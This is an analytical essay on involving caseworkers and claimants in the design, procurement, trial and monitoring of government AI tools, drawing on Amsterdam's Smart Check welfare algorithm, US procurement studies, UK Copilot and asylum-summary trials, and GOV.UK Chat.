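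In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, whose 15 members represent welfare recipients. After two more meetings, the members still opposed it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that their feedback led the city to use fewer variables and leave out ones that could introduce bias, including age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

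A later public notice, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". The council did provide such input, but this wording would lead a reader to think it was a partner in the project, when it had asked the city to end it.

The city next had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four possible measures. The table gives their values for the first model. A "wrong flag" is an application that the model picked out but that didn't need investigating.

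| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and better by the other three. A model generally cannot satisfy all four if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that the groups would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This choice was as much about values as statistics, so claimants had no less reason than data scientists to take part in it.

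To reduce the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among applications that hadn't, it did the reverse. The first model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and this difference nearly disappeared after the reweighting. But the reweighting widened a gap the city hadn't checked, between full-time parents and people without children.

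Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. In most cases the bias had reversed direction. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because the two accounts disagree about whether staff screened the same applications during the pilot.

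The excess of investigations probably occurred because the model's threshold was too low. Over half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could easily have raised the threshold, but the new bias was harder to explain. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

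Smart Check is clear evidence that affected people can change a design. It doesn't show that they improved the tool, because nobody reported testing the same model with and without their changes, and the changed version failed its pilot. The project stopped because of the test results, 20 months after the Participation Council asked for it to end. The council may have influenced the decision indirectly. Its members had warned of a discriminatory system, and after earlier Dutch scandals over benefit algorithms, city officials knew that evidence of bias would be politically dangerous. But the published accounts don't trace the decision to the council's letter.

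Ending the pilot also left the old process in place, in which caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always held that view. The city was probably right to stop using that version of the model, since it had produced more investigations for little gain. It is unknown whether another year of work would have produced something better than the caseworkers.

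### Comparing tools built with and without users

None of these studies compares a tool whose designers involved its users with a similar tool whose designers didn't. A government could make that comparison by paying twelve teams to each build a summariser for disability claims, with the same data, budget and deadline. Six teams, chosen at random, would work with caseworkers and claimants throughout. The others would get the policy documents and a manager's instructions, as suppliers often do. All twelve would log the reason for every major design choice, so researchers could see which choices came from users.

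Caseworkers who had taken no part would then decide several thousand closed claims for which an independent panel had established the correct outcome. The researchers would assign each claim at random to a caseworker using one of the twelve tools or none. They would count how often caseworkers refused someone who qualified or paid someone who didn't, and check whether some groups suffered more of these mistakes. Some government trials measure time saved, but that would not be enough here, because a summary that leaves out a medical letter also saves time.

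The study needs several teams of each kind. With only two tools, one might win because its team had better programmers, and testing the tools on more claims wouldn't reveal that. With six teams of each kind, if involving people made no difference, the teams that involved them would have only a 1 in 924 chance of taking the top six places. A narrower lead would be harder to interpret, and the government might have to repeat the study with more teams.

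Any team could also recommend against building a tool, as groups that use the Situate AI Guidebook can. The team would still have to finish its tool for the test. Comparing the tool's results with claims decided without a tool would then show whether the team's advice had been right.

Twelve tools would be expensive, since Allegheny paid $500,000 for the design of its first model alone. Amsterdam could run a cheaper test with what it already has. It could train Smart Check once with the variables that the Participation Council got removed and once without them, then compare the errors on the same past applications. The results would be incomplete, because the city can't be sure what an investigator would have found in applications that nobody investigated, but they would give some idea of whether the council's changes helped. To judge the council's main demand, that the city use no algorithm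 at all, Amsterdam would have to compare the model with caseworkers who screened the same applications without it.

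## Why agencies seldom involve the people concerned

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients' representatives about Smart Check, but most US federal projects seem to involve no such consultation. Pahlka and other critics of common rules think procedure deters officials. But officials may also lack the skills, buy tools through a process that gives them no chance to consult anyone, or prefer not to share power. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Hiring a researcher won't help much if the director doesn't want to hear from claimants, and even a willing director can't consult them beforehand if the tool arrives with a software update.

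### Permission to ask a question

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval before asking the public standard questions, and the process is slow. An agency first publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days, then sends the plan to OIRA and takes comments for at least another 30. The Congressional Research Service notes that the process takes 90 days or more, on top of the agency's internal reviews. *Getting started*, a guide for researchers at the General Services Administration (GSA), puts the usual time at six to nine months. A team that revises its prototype every two weeks would finish at least six versions before it could send out a questionnaire about the first.

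Much research is exempt from this process, including most usability tests. *Supporting Usability Testing Through Paperwork Reduction Act Flexibilities* (Revesz, 2024), a November memo from OIRA, clarified that the exemption covers even set questions asked during a test. The table shows how the memo and the GSA guide apply to the invented benefits assistant.

| What the team wants to do | Does it need approval? |
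|---|---|
| Ask 500 federal caseworkers the same questions | No, because the Act doesn't cover questions to federal employees |
| Ask nine claimants the same questions | No, if it asks no more than nine in 12 months |
| Watch 40 claimants use a web page that shows their summaries, and ask what confuses them | No |
| Interview 40 claimants, following up whatever each one says | Generally no |
| Send 200 claimants a questionnaire to find suitable people to interview | Yes |
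| Survey claimants and publish the percentages | Yes |
| Ask claimants questions designed to measure whether the programme works | Yes |

A federal agency can therefore interview or survey its own caseworkers without asking OIRA for approval, so it can't cite the Act as its reason for buying a summariser without talking to them. A county or city can't either, because the Act binds only federal agencies.

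The Act is a bigger obstacle to reaching claimants. The team can hold the interviews without approval but may need approval for the questionnaire that would help it find the right people to interview. It also needs approval for most studies that are statistically rigorous enough to show whether involving claimants helped.

Many agencies are stricter than OIRA about what needs approval. Mechanick (2025), in *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, counts nine memos and an FAQ that OIRA has issued since 2010 to explain what agencies may do without approval or with faster approval. Some officials still insisted for years after the 2016 memo that usability tests needed the full process. OIRA ran usability tests on the 2024 memo to make sure nobody could misread it.

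Mechanick blames Pahlka's "cascade of rigidity", here among the cautious lawyers who usually handle compliance. Agencies also add their own layers of review, which often delay a project more than the public comment periods do. Mechanick used to work in OIRA's front office, so he knows the process well but may be inclined to blame agencies. But he also blames the Act, and wants Congress to cut the two comment periods to one.

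Congress has mostly made exceptions instead. *Don't just poke holes in the PRA* (Mechanick, 2025) found 56 bills with exemptions from the Act between 2013 and 2018, and 241 between 2019 and 2024, of which 16 became law.

Some teams have worked within the rules. Designers at 18F, then a digital consultancy inside the government, preferred loosely structured interviews and observed tests, which generally need no approval. The US Digital Service published seven case studies of such research in *User research and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024). GSA's researchers can also use OIRA's umbrella approval for small studies, which cuts the wait to between 7 and 14 working days. These examples partly support Pahlka's explanation. Fear of the Act seems to stop more research than the Act does, but neither explains why an agency would ignore its own staff.

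### Whom to call and how to pay them

In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) put this question to 16 people at three state or local agencies: six leaders, six researchers and developers, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. Each 90-minute session combined an interview about past decisions with an exercise in which participants listed what an agency should consider before adopting a tool. The exercise was necessary because, in the interview, participants seldom brought up barriers to involving the public. Their agencies weren't involving the public, so there was nothing to discuss.

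One agency that builds its own tools did get outside advice on the ethics of its models, from a research committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. At another agency, staff wanted to hear from the community but didn't know whom to approach, how much time to ask for or whether they could pay participants. A manager there said meetings would have to be after five or at weekends. Some staff planned to ask another department, such as the equity office, how to do it.

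They also worried that technical staff and the public would not understand each other. One leader had watched people with no technical background sit through meetings without any idea what the others were talking about. A researcher had seen "perfectly well-intentioned analysts not hearing or understanding" what local people told them. The comic strips that Kuo and colleagues used with homeless people were designed to address this problem, but the agencies may not have known that such methods existed. Kawakami and colleagues recommend a national collection of case studies, and training for managers as well as for the staff who operate the tools.

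These findings support the explanation that agencies lack the skills to involve people. The missing skills are fairly ordinary, and a community organiser would have most of them. But the sample is small, and the researchers seem to have drawn it from the same fieldwork as the Situate AI Guidebook, so neither study independently confirms the other. The researchers also believe these agencies were more advanced than most.

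Federal officials describe a different shortage. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors reviewed 13 purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. Officials there and at the Department of Commerce described difficulties in six areas:

- access to experts
- ownership of data and intellectual property
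- slow timetables and unsuitable kinds of contract
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing before purchase and continuous evaluation afterwards
- prices and overall cost

The experts the agencies lacked were data scientists, software engineers and cybersecurity specialists. Officials working on a tool for veterans' benefit claims, for example, struggled to decide how to judge the bids because they had too few technical people. That shortage is a real problem, but a data scientist can't tell them which medical letters caseworkers tend to miss. None of the six areas is about reaching caseworkers or claimants. The auditors were asking about purchasing, so officials may not have thought of these people. Even that would be revealing, since requirements were among the hardest things for officials to write.

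### Tools that nobody asked for

An agency can hardly consult people about a requirement it never wrote. GAO distinguishes purchases that an agency directs from those that a supplier drives. GSA bought software to track building maintenance and got a chatbot that the supplier had offered as an extra. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought medical software containing AI. GAO cites both as cases where industry offered a product and the agency had no specific AI requirement. GAO's auditors acknowledge that buying this way is quick, but they warn of unexpected costs and of models that become less reliable over time.

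Agencies sometimes skip requirements on purpose. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which picks out possible targets in images for people to assess, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as fast as possible. Officials then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they needed. They are now adding performance measures to later contracts to judge results against what users need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, also short of time, used an existing contract to get a tool to help communities plan for disasters. The contract didn't let it require the supplier to test and improve the tool after the award. The agency had retired the tool by February 2026.

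Cities have even more ways around the normal process. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments. Five of the seven cities couldn't build AI themselves. A full purchase starts with a published request for proposals. In one city, ten employees then score each bid from 1 to 15 on points such as the project plan, and invite the best three suppliers to give a demonstration. But much of the AI that cities use never goes through this:

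- Staff can buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card if the price is below a set limit.
- Free tools, such as the basic version of ChatGPT, may need no purchase at all.
- Companies, foundations and universities donate tools. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without changing the terms.

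Cities set the price limits because they treat expensive purchases as the risky ones. That works for school buses, but a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to a company. An IT leader in one city said his department often didn't know what other departments had bought until after the purchase.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process. They didn't count purchases, and they found their interviewees through personal contacts, so "most" is an impression, though a plausible one. If it's right, a rule that makes agencies consult caseworkers before they publish a tender will miss a large share of the tools that caseworkers use.

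### What staff can ask of a supplier

In a full purchase, city staff can ask a great deal of the supplier. Several cities borrow questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that shares templates. Its fact sheet includes questions about what data the supplier trained the model on, how it tested the model and what it has done about fairness. A companion set of contract terms would require the supplier to fix problems and let the city audit the tool.

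Cities struggled to get answers from suppliers, who refused to say whether they would train their models on the city's data or how accuracy differed between groups of people. Many called the information proprietary. Some wouldn't let cities switch off new AI features in software they already used. Staff didn't always know how to interpret the answers they did get. One privacy specialist could ask for a standard measure of a model's fit but couldn't tell whether the number was good. In another city, nobody raised the risk that a chatbot would give residents wrong information.

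Timing makes this worse, because cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled tool. Several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. The developers and dietitians in earlier studies discovered many of their criteria only by looking at a model's output, but a city that has seen only a sales demonstration has to write down its criteria before it can do the same.

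One IT director, whose city made an AI review compulsory, cancelled a purchase when the supplier told her that basic performance figures were proprietary. Reviewers in other cities had no authority to do this, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. All these cities faced much the same suppliers. The way governments buy therefore explains a lot, but part of it is a city's choice whether to let reviewers stop a purchase.

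Small agencies have less bargaining power with suppliers than large ones. A city official told Kawakami and colleagues about an AI tool that assessed road conditions and kept directing repairs to the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The supplier refused to explain why. The official doubted that stricter contracts would solve this, because companies could sell to a less demanding city instead. The official wanted federal standards with some enforcement.

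### Convincing people instead of asking them

Leaders and developers in the same study often spoke of "convincing" frontline staff that AI was worth using. They thought staff misunderstood the technology or feared for their jobs. The frontline workers had other worries. One had piloted a tool that supposedly required her only to push a button, but she said someone would have to enter the data consistently for every family. She called it "death by a 1,000 cuts". A team that thinks she is afraid of AI will try to reassure her instead of reducing the data entry.

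Agencies did involve frontline staff, but late. Managers checked whether a model's most important variables made sense, and some workers tried out the finished tool in a pilot that looks like consultation on paper. They had no say in what the tool should predict or whether they could overrule it. One worker said colleagues put little effort into the pilot, perhaps because they were short of time, didn't want to insult the developers or didn't know what feedback the developers wanted.

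Not everyone in charge agreed with this approach. One researcher kept telling colleagues that the agency's tools served its targets more than families, and said people were "tired of me saying" so. Another participant said that letting a community help shape a predictive model "still feels a little foreign", and doubted that the agency had good ways to do it.

That last remark could support either explanation, since an agency that has never shared a decision may be unwilling, inexperienced or both. One way to find out would be to offer these agencies a list of willing parents, a budget and an experienced facilitator. Those that lacked only the skill should accept, while those that didn't want to share power would probably give another reason to decline.

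Some lawyers had advised agencies not to build decision-making tools at all, because the scores might become evidence in a lawsuit. Frontline workers also feared that a parent's attorney would use a favourable score in court to get children returned to a home the workers thought unsafe. One leader tried to "stay away from the attorneys" because they seemed to see only risks. Others wanted to involve lawyers earlier, which seems wiser if the lawyers will see the scores in court anyway. A lawyer who worries about written scores may also worry that consulting claimants would create a written record of their objections.

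The best evidence that officials' own needs guide their choices comes from Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024). For *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, they interviewed seven politicians and 13 public servants in Chile and Uruguay about software that sorts and summarises citizens' comments on policy. Both groups thought about their careers and how to show that their work was legitimate. The politicians needed voters' approval, so they wanted features that would show that the process was fair and used modern technology. The public servants needed their superiors' approval and wanted to get through the comments faster, though also with more empathy for the people who wrote them.

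Citizens' needs influenced the design mostly through what would make officials look good, even though the software was meant to help government listen to citizens. Nobody was clear about who should promote the tools or deal with any harm they caused, and each group blamed the other for how little government used them. The Brazilian classifier similarly lacked a sponsor. Guridi and colleagues found their first interviewees through a co-author who had served in Chile's government, and 20 people can't represent two civil services. But the officials had little to gain by describing their motives this way, which makes their account more believable.

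### What involvement costs

Some reluctance is reasonable, because consultation lengthens procurement, and an agency may not have the time. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time what they are buying is no longer new.

*Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI* (Miller, 2025), a set of interviews published by the United Nations, includes advice from Bijon Islam, who runs a consultancy in Bangladesh. His first lesson from a pilot scheme to get finance to small businesses was to keep its scope narrow. He also warned against "over-workshopping", in which large workshops delay the start of the pilot, and recommended working closely and early with the few government bodies that mattered most. This is one consultant's experience, and his project wasn't an AI tool. Although a conference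 for 200 stakeholders would go against his advice, six interviews with caseworkers would be consistent with it.

Taking part also burdens the people involved. A participant in *Studying Up* observed that when an agency invites the families it serves to discuss a system that may have hurt them, it asks much more of them than of its own staff. Frontline workers have to fit the meetings around their cases.

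Money is usually the smaller problem. Paying 12 claimants $50 an hour for three two-hour meetings would cost an agency $3,600, while Allegheny County paid $500,000 for the design of its first model. The staff time needed to find the claimants, prepare material they can follow and deal with what they say would cost several times as much as the payments, but still far less than the model.

### Changes that need no new law

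A federal agency's lawyers could start by publishing a one-page list of research that needs no approval and letting teams go ahead without checking each time. Mechanick notes that agencies can cut internal layers of review without any change to the Act. The agency could also get umbrella approval for the questionnaires that help to find claimants before any project needs that approval.

Any agency could also require staff to register every AI tool before they use it, including free, donated and piggybacked ones. Three of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up AI reviews separate from formal purchasing, which can catch such tools. The agency could use the registration form to ask what problem the tool solves and which caseworkers have said they have that problem. The reviewer would need the authority to refuse a tool and the judgment to approve a simple one, such as a spelling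 checker, in five minutes. Otherwise, the form would become another of the layers Pahlka describes.

For larger purchases, an agency can put a caseworker and someone who advises claimants on its cross-functional team. It can pay outsiders where its rules allow, meet in the evening and show people real output before it finalises the contract. Maven's officials gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. An agency buying a summariser could do the same and have caseworkers test the products.

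Agencies could also write down what they learn. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that scanned veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the cost. Officials kept no record of the lessons, although the department was buying other tools for suicide prevention. GAO found that none of the four agencies required such records, and all four agreed to change this. The records could easily include whom the agency consulted, when, and what it changed as a result.

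It is hard for an agency to commit itself to sharing power. An agency head could promise not to release an AI benefits assistant until she has answered claimants' objections, but without a law her successor could drop the promise.

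## What trials and monitoring of government AI measure

Monitoring an AI tool after launch may not reveal needs that an agency never asked caseworkers or claimants about, because somebody still has to choose what to check. M-25-21 already requires US agencies to monitor high-impact AI, and several British departments have published trials. But if nobody decided what a good summary was, the benefits agency could monitor its hypothetical assistant for years without learning that it leaves out medical letters.

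The word "monitoring" also covers two activities. An agency monitors a tool by repeatedly checking how well it works in use. Outsiders monitor adoption by estimating how much governments use AI for any purpose. These estimates don't measure how well the tools work, since a government could use more AI while its tools got worse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two activities and covers only checks on particular systems.

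### What an agency can track

The table applies six common measures to the benefits assistant.

| Measure | How the agency could get it | Who needs it most | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare a sample of summaries with the full files | Claimants and caseworkers | Any fault the agency doesn't count as an error |
| Errors by group | Split the same sample by language, disability and so on | Claimants in small groups, and oversight bodies | Groups too small to compare |
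| Overrides | Count the summaries that caseworkers reject | Caseworkers and developers | Bad summaries that tired staff accept |
| Complaints and appeals | Count them and read them | Claimants | People who don't know the tool exists |
| Time | Ask staff, or watch them | Managers | Delays the tool causes for somebody else |
| Usefulness | Watch what caseworkers do with a summary | Caseworkers | Harm to claimants |

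Most of these numbers are hard to interpret on their own. A high override count, like the one for Allegheny County's "mandatory" cases, could mean that the tool is poor, that the staff are stubborn, or that the staff know something that isn't in the records.

Time is usually the easiest thing to measure, because an agency can ask its own staff. It also matters most to whoever pays for the licences. Accuracy takes more work to measure, because someone has to read the files.

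### What practitioners found hard

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal officials, companies, researchers and other outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring. The questions about the benefits assistant are invented:

- **Functionality:** does it still find contradictory medical evidence after an update?
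- **Operations:** is it running when the office opens?
- **Human factors:** do caseworkers understand the summaries and notice mistakes in them?
- **Security:** could an outsider get at the medical files through it?
- **Compliance:** does it keep the records the law requires?
- **Large-scale impacts:** are more disabled people losing benefits?

Workshop participants described several difficulties that arose because nobody had made certain decisions before the launch. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. Without a baseline, an agency that finds errors in 6 per cent of summaries can't tell whether the tool has got worse. Participants were also unsure what to do with an alert, and asked who had the authority to act on one.

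Another problem is finding out the right answer. To know that a summary left out a letter, someone has to find the letter. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct answers for live systems often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. An appeal might eventually reveal the omission, but the claimant may not appeal.

User feedback doesn't fill the gap. One participant expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that people may not report harm because they don't know they can. Relying on users to report harm therefore excludes most claimants, as the American option to comment does.

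Participants mentioned two problems in choosing measures. The first is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For instance, a supplier rewarded for a low override rate may make the override button harder to find. The second is the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. An agency with a dashboard of log-ins, for example, will tend to study those.

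Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at the workshops than of the published research. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a field study that is exempt from full ethical review.

The report lists problems but doesn't measure how common they are. It also reflects the views of the people who attended its workshops. The 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as computing providers, deployers, outside evaluators or academic researchers, and Rao and colleagues list no group of caseworkers or claimants.

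### Three trials of one assistant

British departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, more thoroughly than most government tools. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial. Two departments that took part also ran their own studies: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

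| | Across government | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Period | September to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 | October to December 2024 |
| Who took part in the research | 7,115 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 300 staff who kept diaries, plus small interview and observation groups |
| How researchers measured time | Users chose a range, such as "more than an hour" | Researchers compared the two groups' answers | Users estimated each task with and without Copilot, and researchers watched 11 people work |
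| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours for drafting a document to minus 0.6 hours for scheduling |

The Government Digital Service's estimate that Copilot saved users an average of 26 minutes received a lot of weight, although it came from a multiple-choice survey question. The Service took the midpoint of the range each user picked and averaged the results. It had no comparison group, and only about 36 per cent of licence holders answered. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but people who liked Copilot probably had more reason to fill in the survey. The Service also couldn't establish how people had spent the time they saved.

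Usage figures are another reason for caution. Across government, about 80 per cent of licence holders had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. At the Department for Business and Trade, the average licence holder used it for 72 actions in 63 working days, a little over one a day, though a single action can save half an hour if it summarises a long meeting. Among respondents to the cross-government survey, 39 per cent said they used Copilot several times a day, so they may have been keener than most licence holders.

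The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by surveying staff who had no licence and adjusting for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. Its estimate was lower, at 19 minutes. The department acknowledges that it gave out licences first come, first served, took no measurements before the trial and relied entirely on what staff reported. Of the users, 73 per cent thought their work had improved, but the department did not check the work. The trial also left out frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, so it provides little evidence on whether Copilot would help staff who deal with claimants.

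### Where the diaries and the observations disagree

The Department for Business and Trade took more care over what counts as a saving. For one week, staff recorded every task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the researchers counted all the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average saving from brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours from generating images into a loss of half an hour.

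Researchers then watched six people complete assigned tasks with Copilot and five complete them without it. An analyst who didn't know which outputs came from Copilot users scored the work out of five. The diary figures below include the adjustments.

| Task | Time saved, from diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
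| Summarising | 48 minutes | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot made summarising much faster in both the diaries and the observed tasks. For data analysis, the diaries show a time saving, but the observed users were slower and less accurate. Observed users produced slides nearly eight minutes faster but made far more mistakes, so a manager who tracked only time would have called it a success. The diaries show a saving of 12 minutes on email, but the observed users saved only 13 seconds.

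Eleven people are too few to settle any of this. One weak analyst could have lowered the data scores, and the researchers treat the observations as supplementary. But the disagreement is a good reason to observe more people before relying on a survey. The department also interviewed staff without licences, who hadn't noticed their colleagues getting more done. Of the diary-keepers, 43 per cent said they had never come across false information from Copilot, but some may not have noticed it.

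All three trials collected their evidence from civil servants. That is reasonable for software that drafts internal emails, but it leaves out the people who receive the letters and decisions Copilot helps write.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has tested a tool very similar to the invented benefits assistant. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official deciding the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 decision-makers used it in a first eight-week phase and 45 in a second, with 15 in a comparison group each time. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with the tool took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts, a 32 per cent reduction, which implies about 49 minutes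 instead of 72.

But technical specialists had checked every summary before any decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial measured the tool without its known failures. If officials used it on 10,000 cases without that check, about 900 might get a faulty summary. If the Home Office kept the check, it would have to subtract the specialists' time from the time saved, and the published evaluation doesn't report how long they took.

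The same problem affects the finding on quality. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of sampled decisions in both groups, so the Home Office concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse. But this comparison could only have tested the effect of summaries that had already passed inspection. The Home Office also had too few cases to check whether outcomes differed for most groups of applicants, and it recommended continuous monitoring in any wider rollout.

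Decision-makers turned out to need references to the transcript, which the designers had left out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some users saved little time because they had to search the transcript for the passage. Only 42 per cent of the 26 people who answered the first survey thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. A few interviews with paper summaries might have revealed the need for references before anyone built the tool.

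A separate pilot tested an AI tool for searching policy on applicants' home countries, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30. Users saved 37 minutes a case, more than with the summaries. Only 54 per cent of those surveyed said they would carry on using it, which suggests that time saved doesn't fully reflect how useful staff find a tool.

The evaluation drew on logs, surveys and interviews with decision-makers, and on checks of their decisions. It reports no surveys or interviews with asylum applicants. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, nobody tells applicants when officials use the tools in their cases, so they would have had trouble volunteering an opinion. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that models trained mostly on English-language material may misread interviews with people whose first language isn't English. The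 group campaigns against these tools, and neither it nor the Home Office measures how often this happens.

None of the decision-makers the Home Office interviewed thought the summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, since people often can't tell what has influenced them. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law website, points out that both tools write new text for the official to consider instead of just indexing existing material. The opinion could help applicants challenge decisions in court.

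The Home Office could learn more by going through fifty summaries with the applicants, their lawyers and interpreters. A specialist can check a summary against the transcript, but the applicant is better placed to notice when it gives three lines to his journey and half a line to the arrest that made him leave.

### Testing a chatbot on the public

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services, so its users are also the people it affects. In its two public pilots, the Government Digital Service (GDS) measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. Assessed accuracy rose from an early benchmark of 76 per cent to 90 per cent, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says there is clear evidence that the tool saves people time.

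Trust is an awkward measure of a government chatbot's success, because the department wants people to trust it but users are better off trusting it only when it is right. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that some users of the first version dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name, although the answers were not yet accurate enough for the site. Researchers could measure whether users trust only correct answers by including some wrong ones in a test and counting how many the participants question. Participants would first need to consent to a test that may contain errors.

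*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the government also hopes the chatbot will reduce pressure on its other services. Fewer helpline calls would look like progress on a dashboard, even if some people didn't call because the chatbot had given them a confident wrong answer about their pension. To tell whether users had been helped or misled, the government would have to follow up with some of them a few weeks later and find out whether they had claimed what they were entitled to.

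*GOV.UK Chat launches* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the team made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app without publicity for seven weeks before the chatbot's official launch in May 2026, to watch people use it in real conditions. The app had 563,000 registered users by the launch. If one in ten of them asked one question a month and 10 per cent of answers were inaccurate, about 5,600 people a month would get an inaccurate answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors are about and how often helpline staff get the same questions wrong.

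### A monitoring plan built from one need

A trial happens once, and its results can come out long after the tool has changed. The Department for Business and Trade published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. Monitoring has to be quicker, and somebody has to decide in advance what will happen if the results are bad. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) tells British teams to write a test plan, measure success, then choose whether to continue, change the idea, pause or stop.

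These two plans for the benefits assistant are invented. The one on the right starts from the caseworker who nearly refused a claim because the summary left out the letter on page 87.

| | Generic plan | Plan built from the need |
|---|---|---|
| Need | None stated | The caseworker needs to see medical evidence that contradicts the claim form, so that she doesn't refuse someone who qualifies |
| Measure | "Accuracy and user satisfaction" | Files in which the summary misses such evidence |
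| Method | The supplier reports every quarter | Each month, a reviewer reads random closed files in full until she has found 50 that contain such evidence |
| Threshold | None | Six misses out of 50 |
| Action | "Appropriate steps" | Caseworkers go back to reading all the medical evidence, and the agency rechecks that month's refusals |
| Who decides | "The project team" | A named official who had no part in buying the tool |
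| Claimants' role | A comment form on the website | Every refusal letter lists the medical evidence in the summary and asks whether anything is missing |

The threshold follows from the acceptance test, in which the assistant had to catch at least 95 per cent of contradictions. An assistant that still catches exactly 95 per cent will miss two or three out of 50 in a typical month, and will miss six or more by chance only about once every two years. If it starts to miss one in five, the monthly check has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the decline in the first month. For a decline to one in ten, the chance is 38 per cent in any one month and about 77 per cent within three months.

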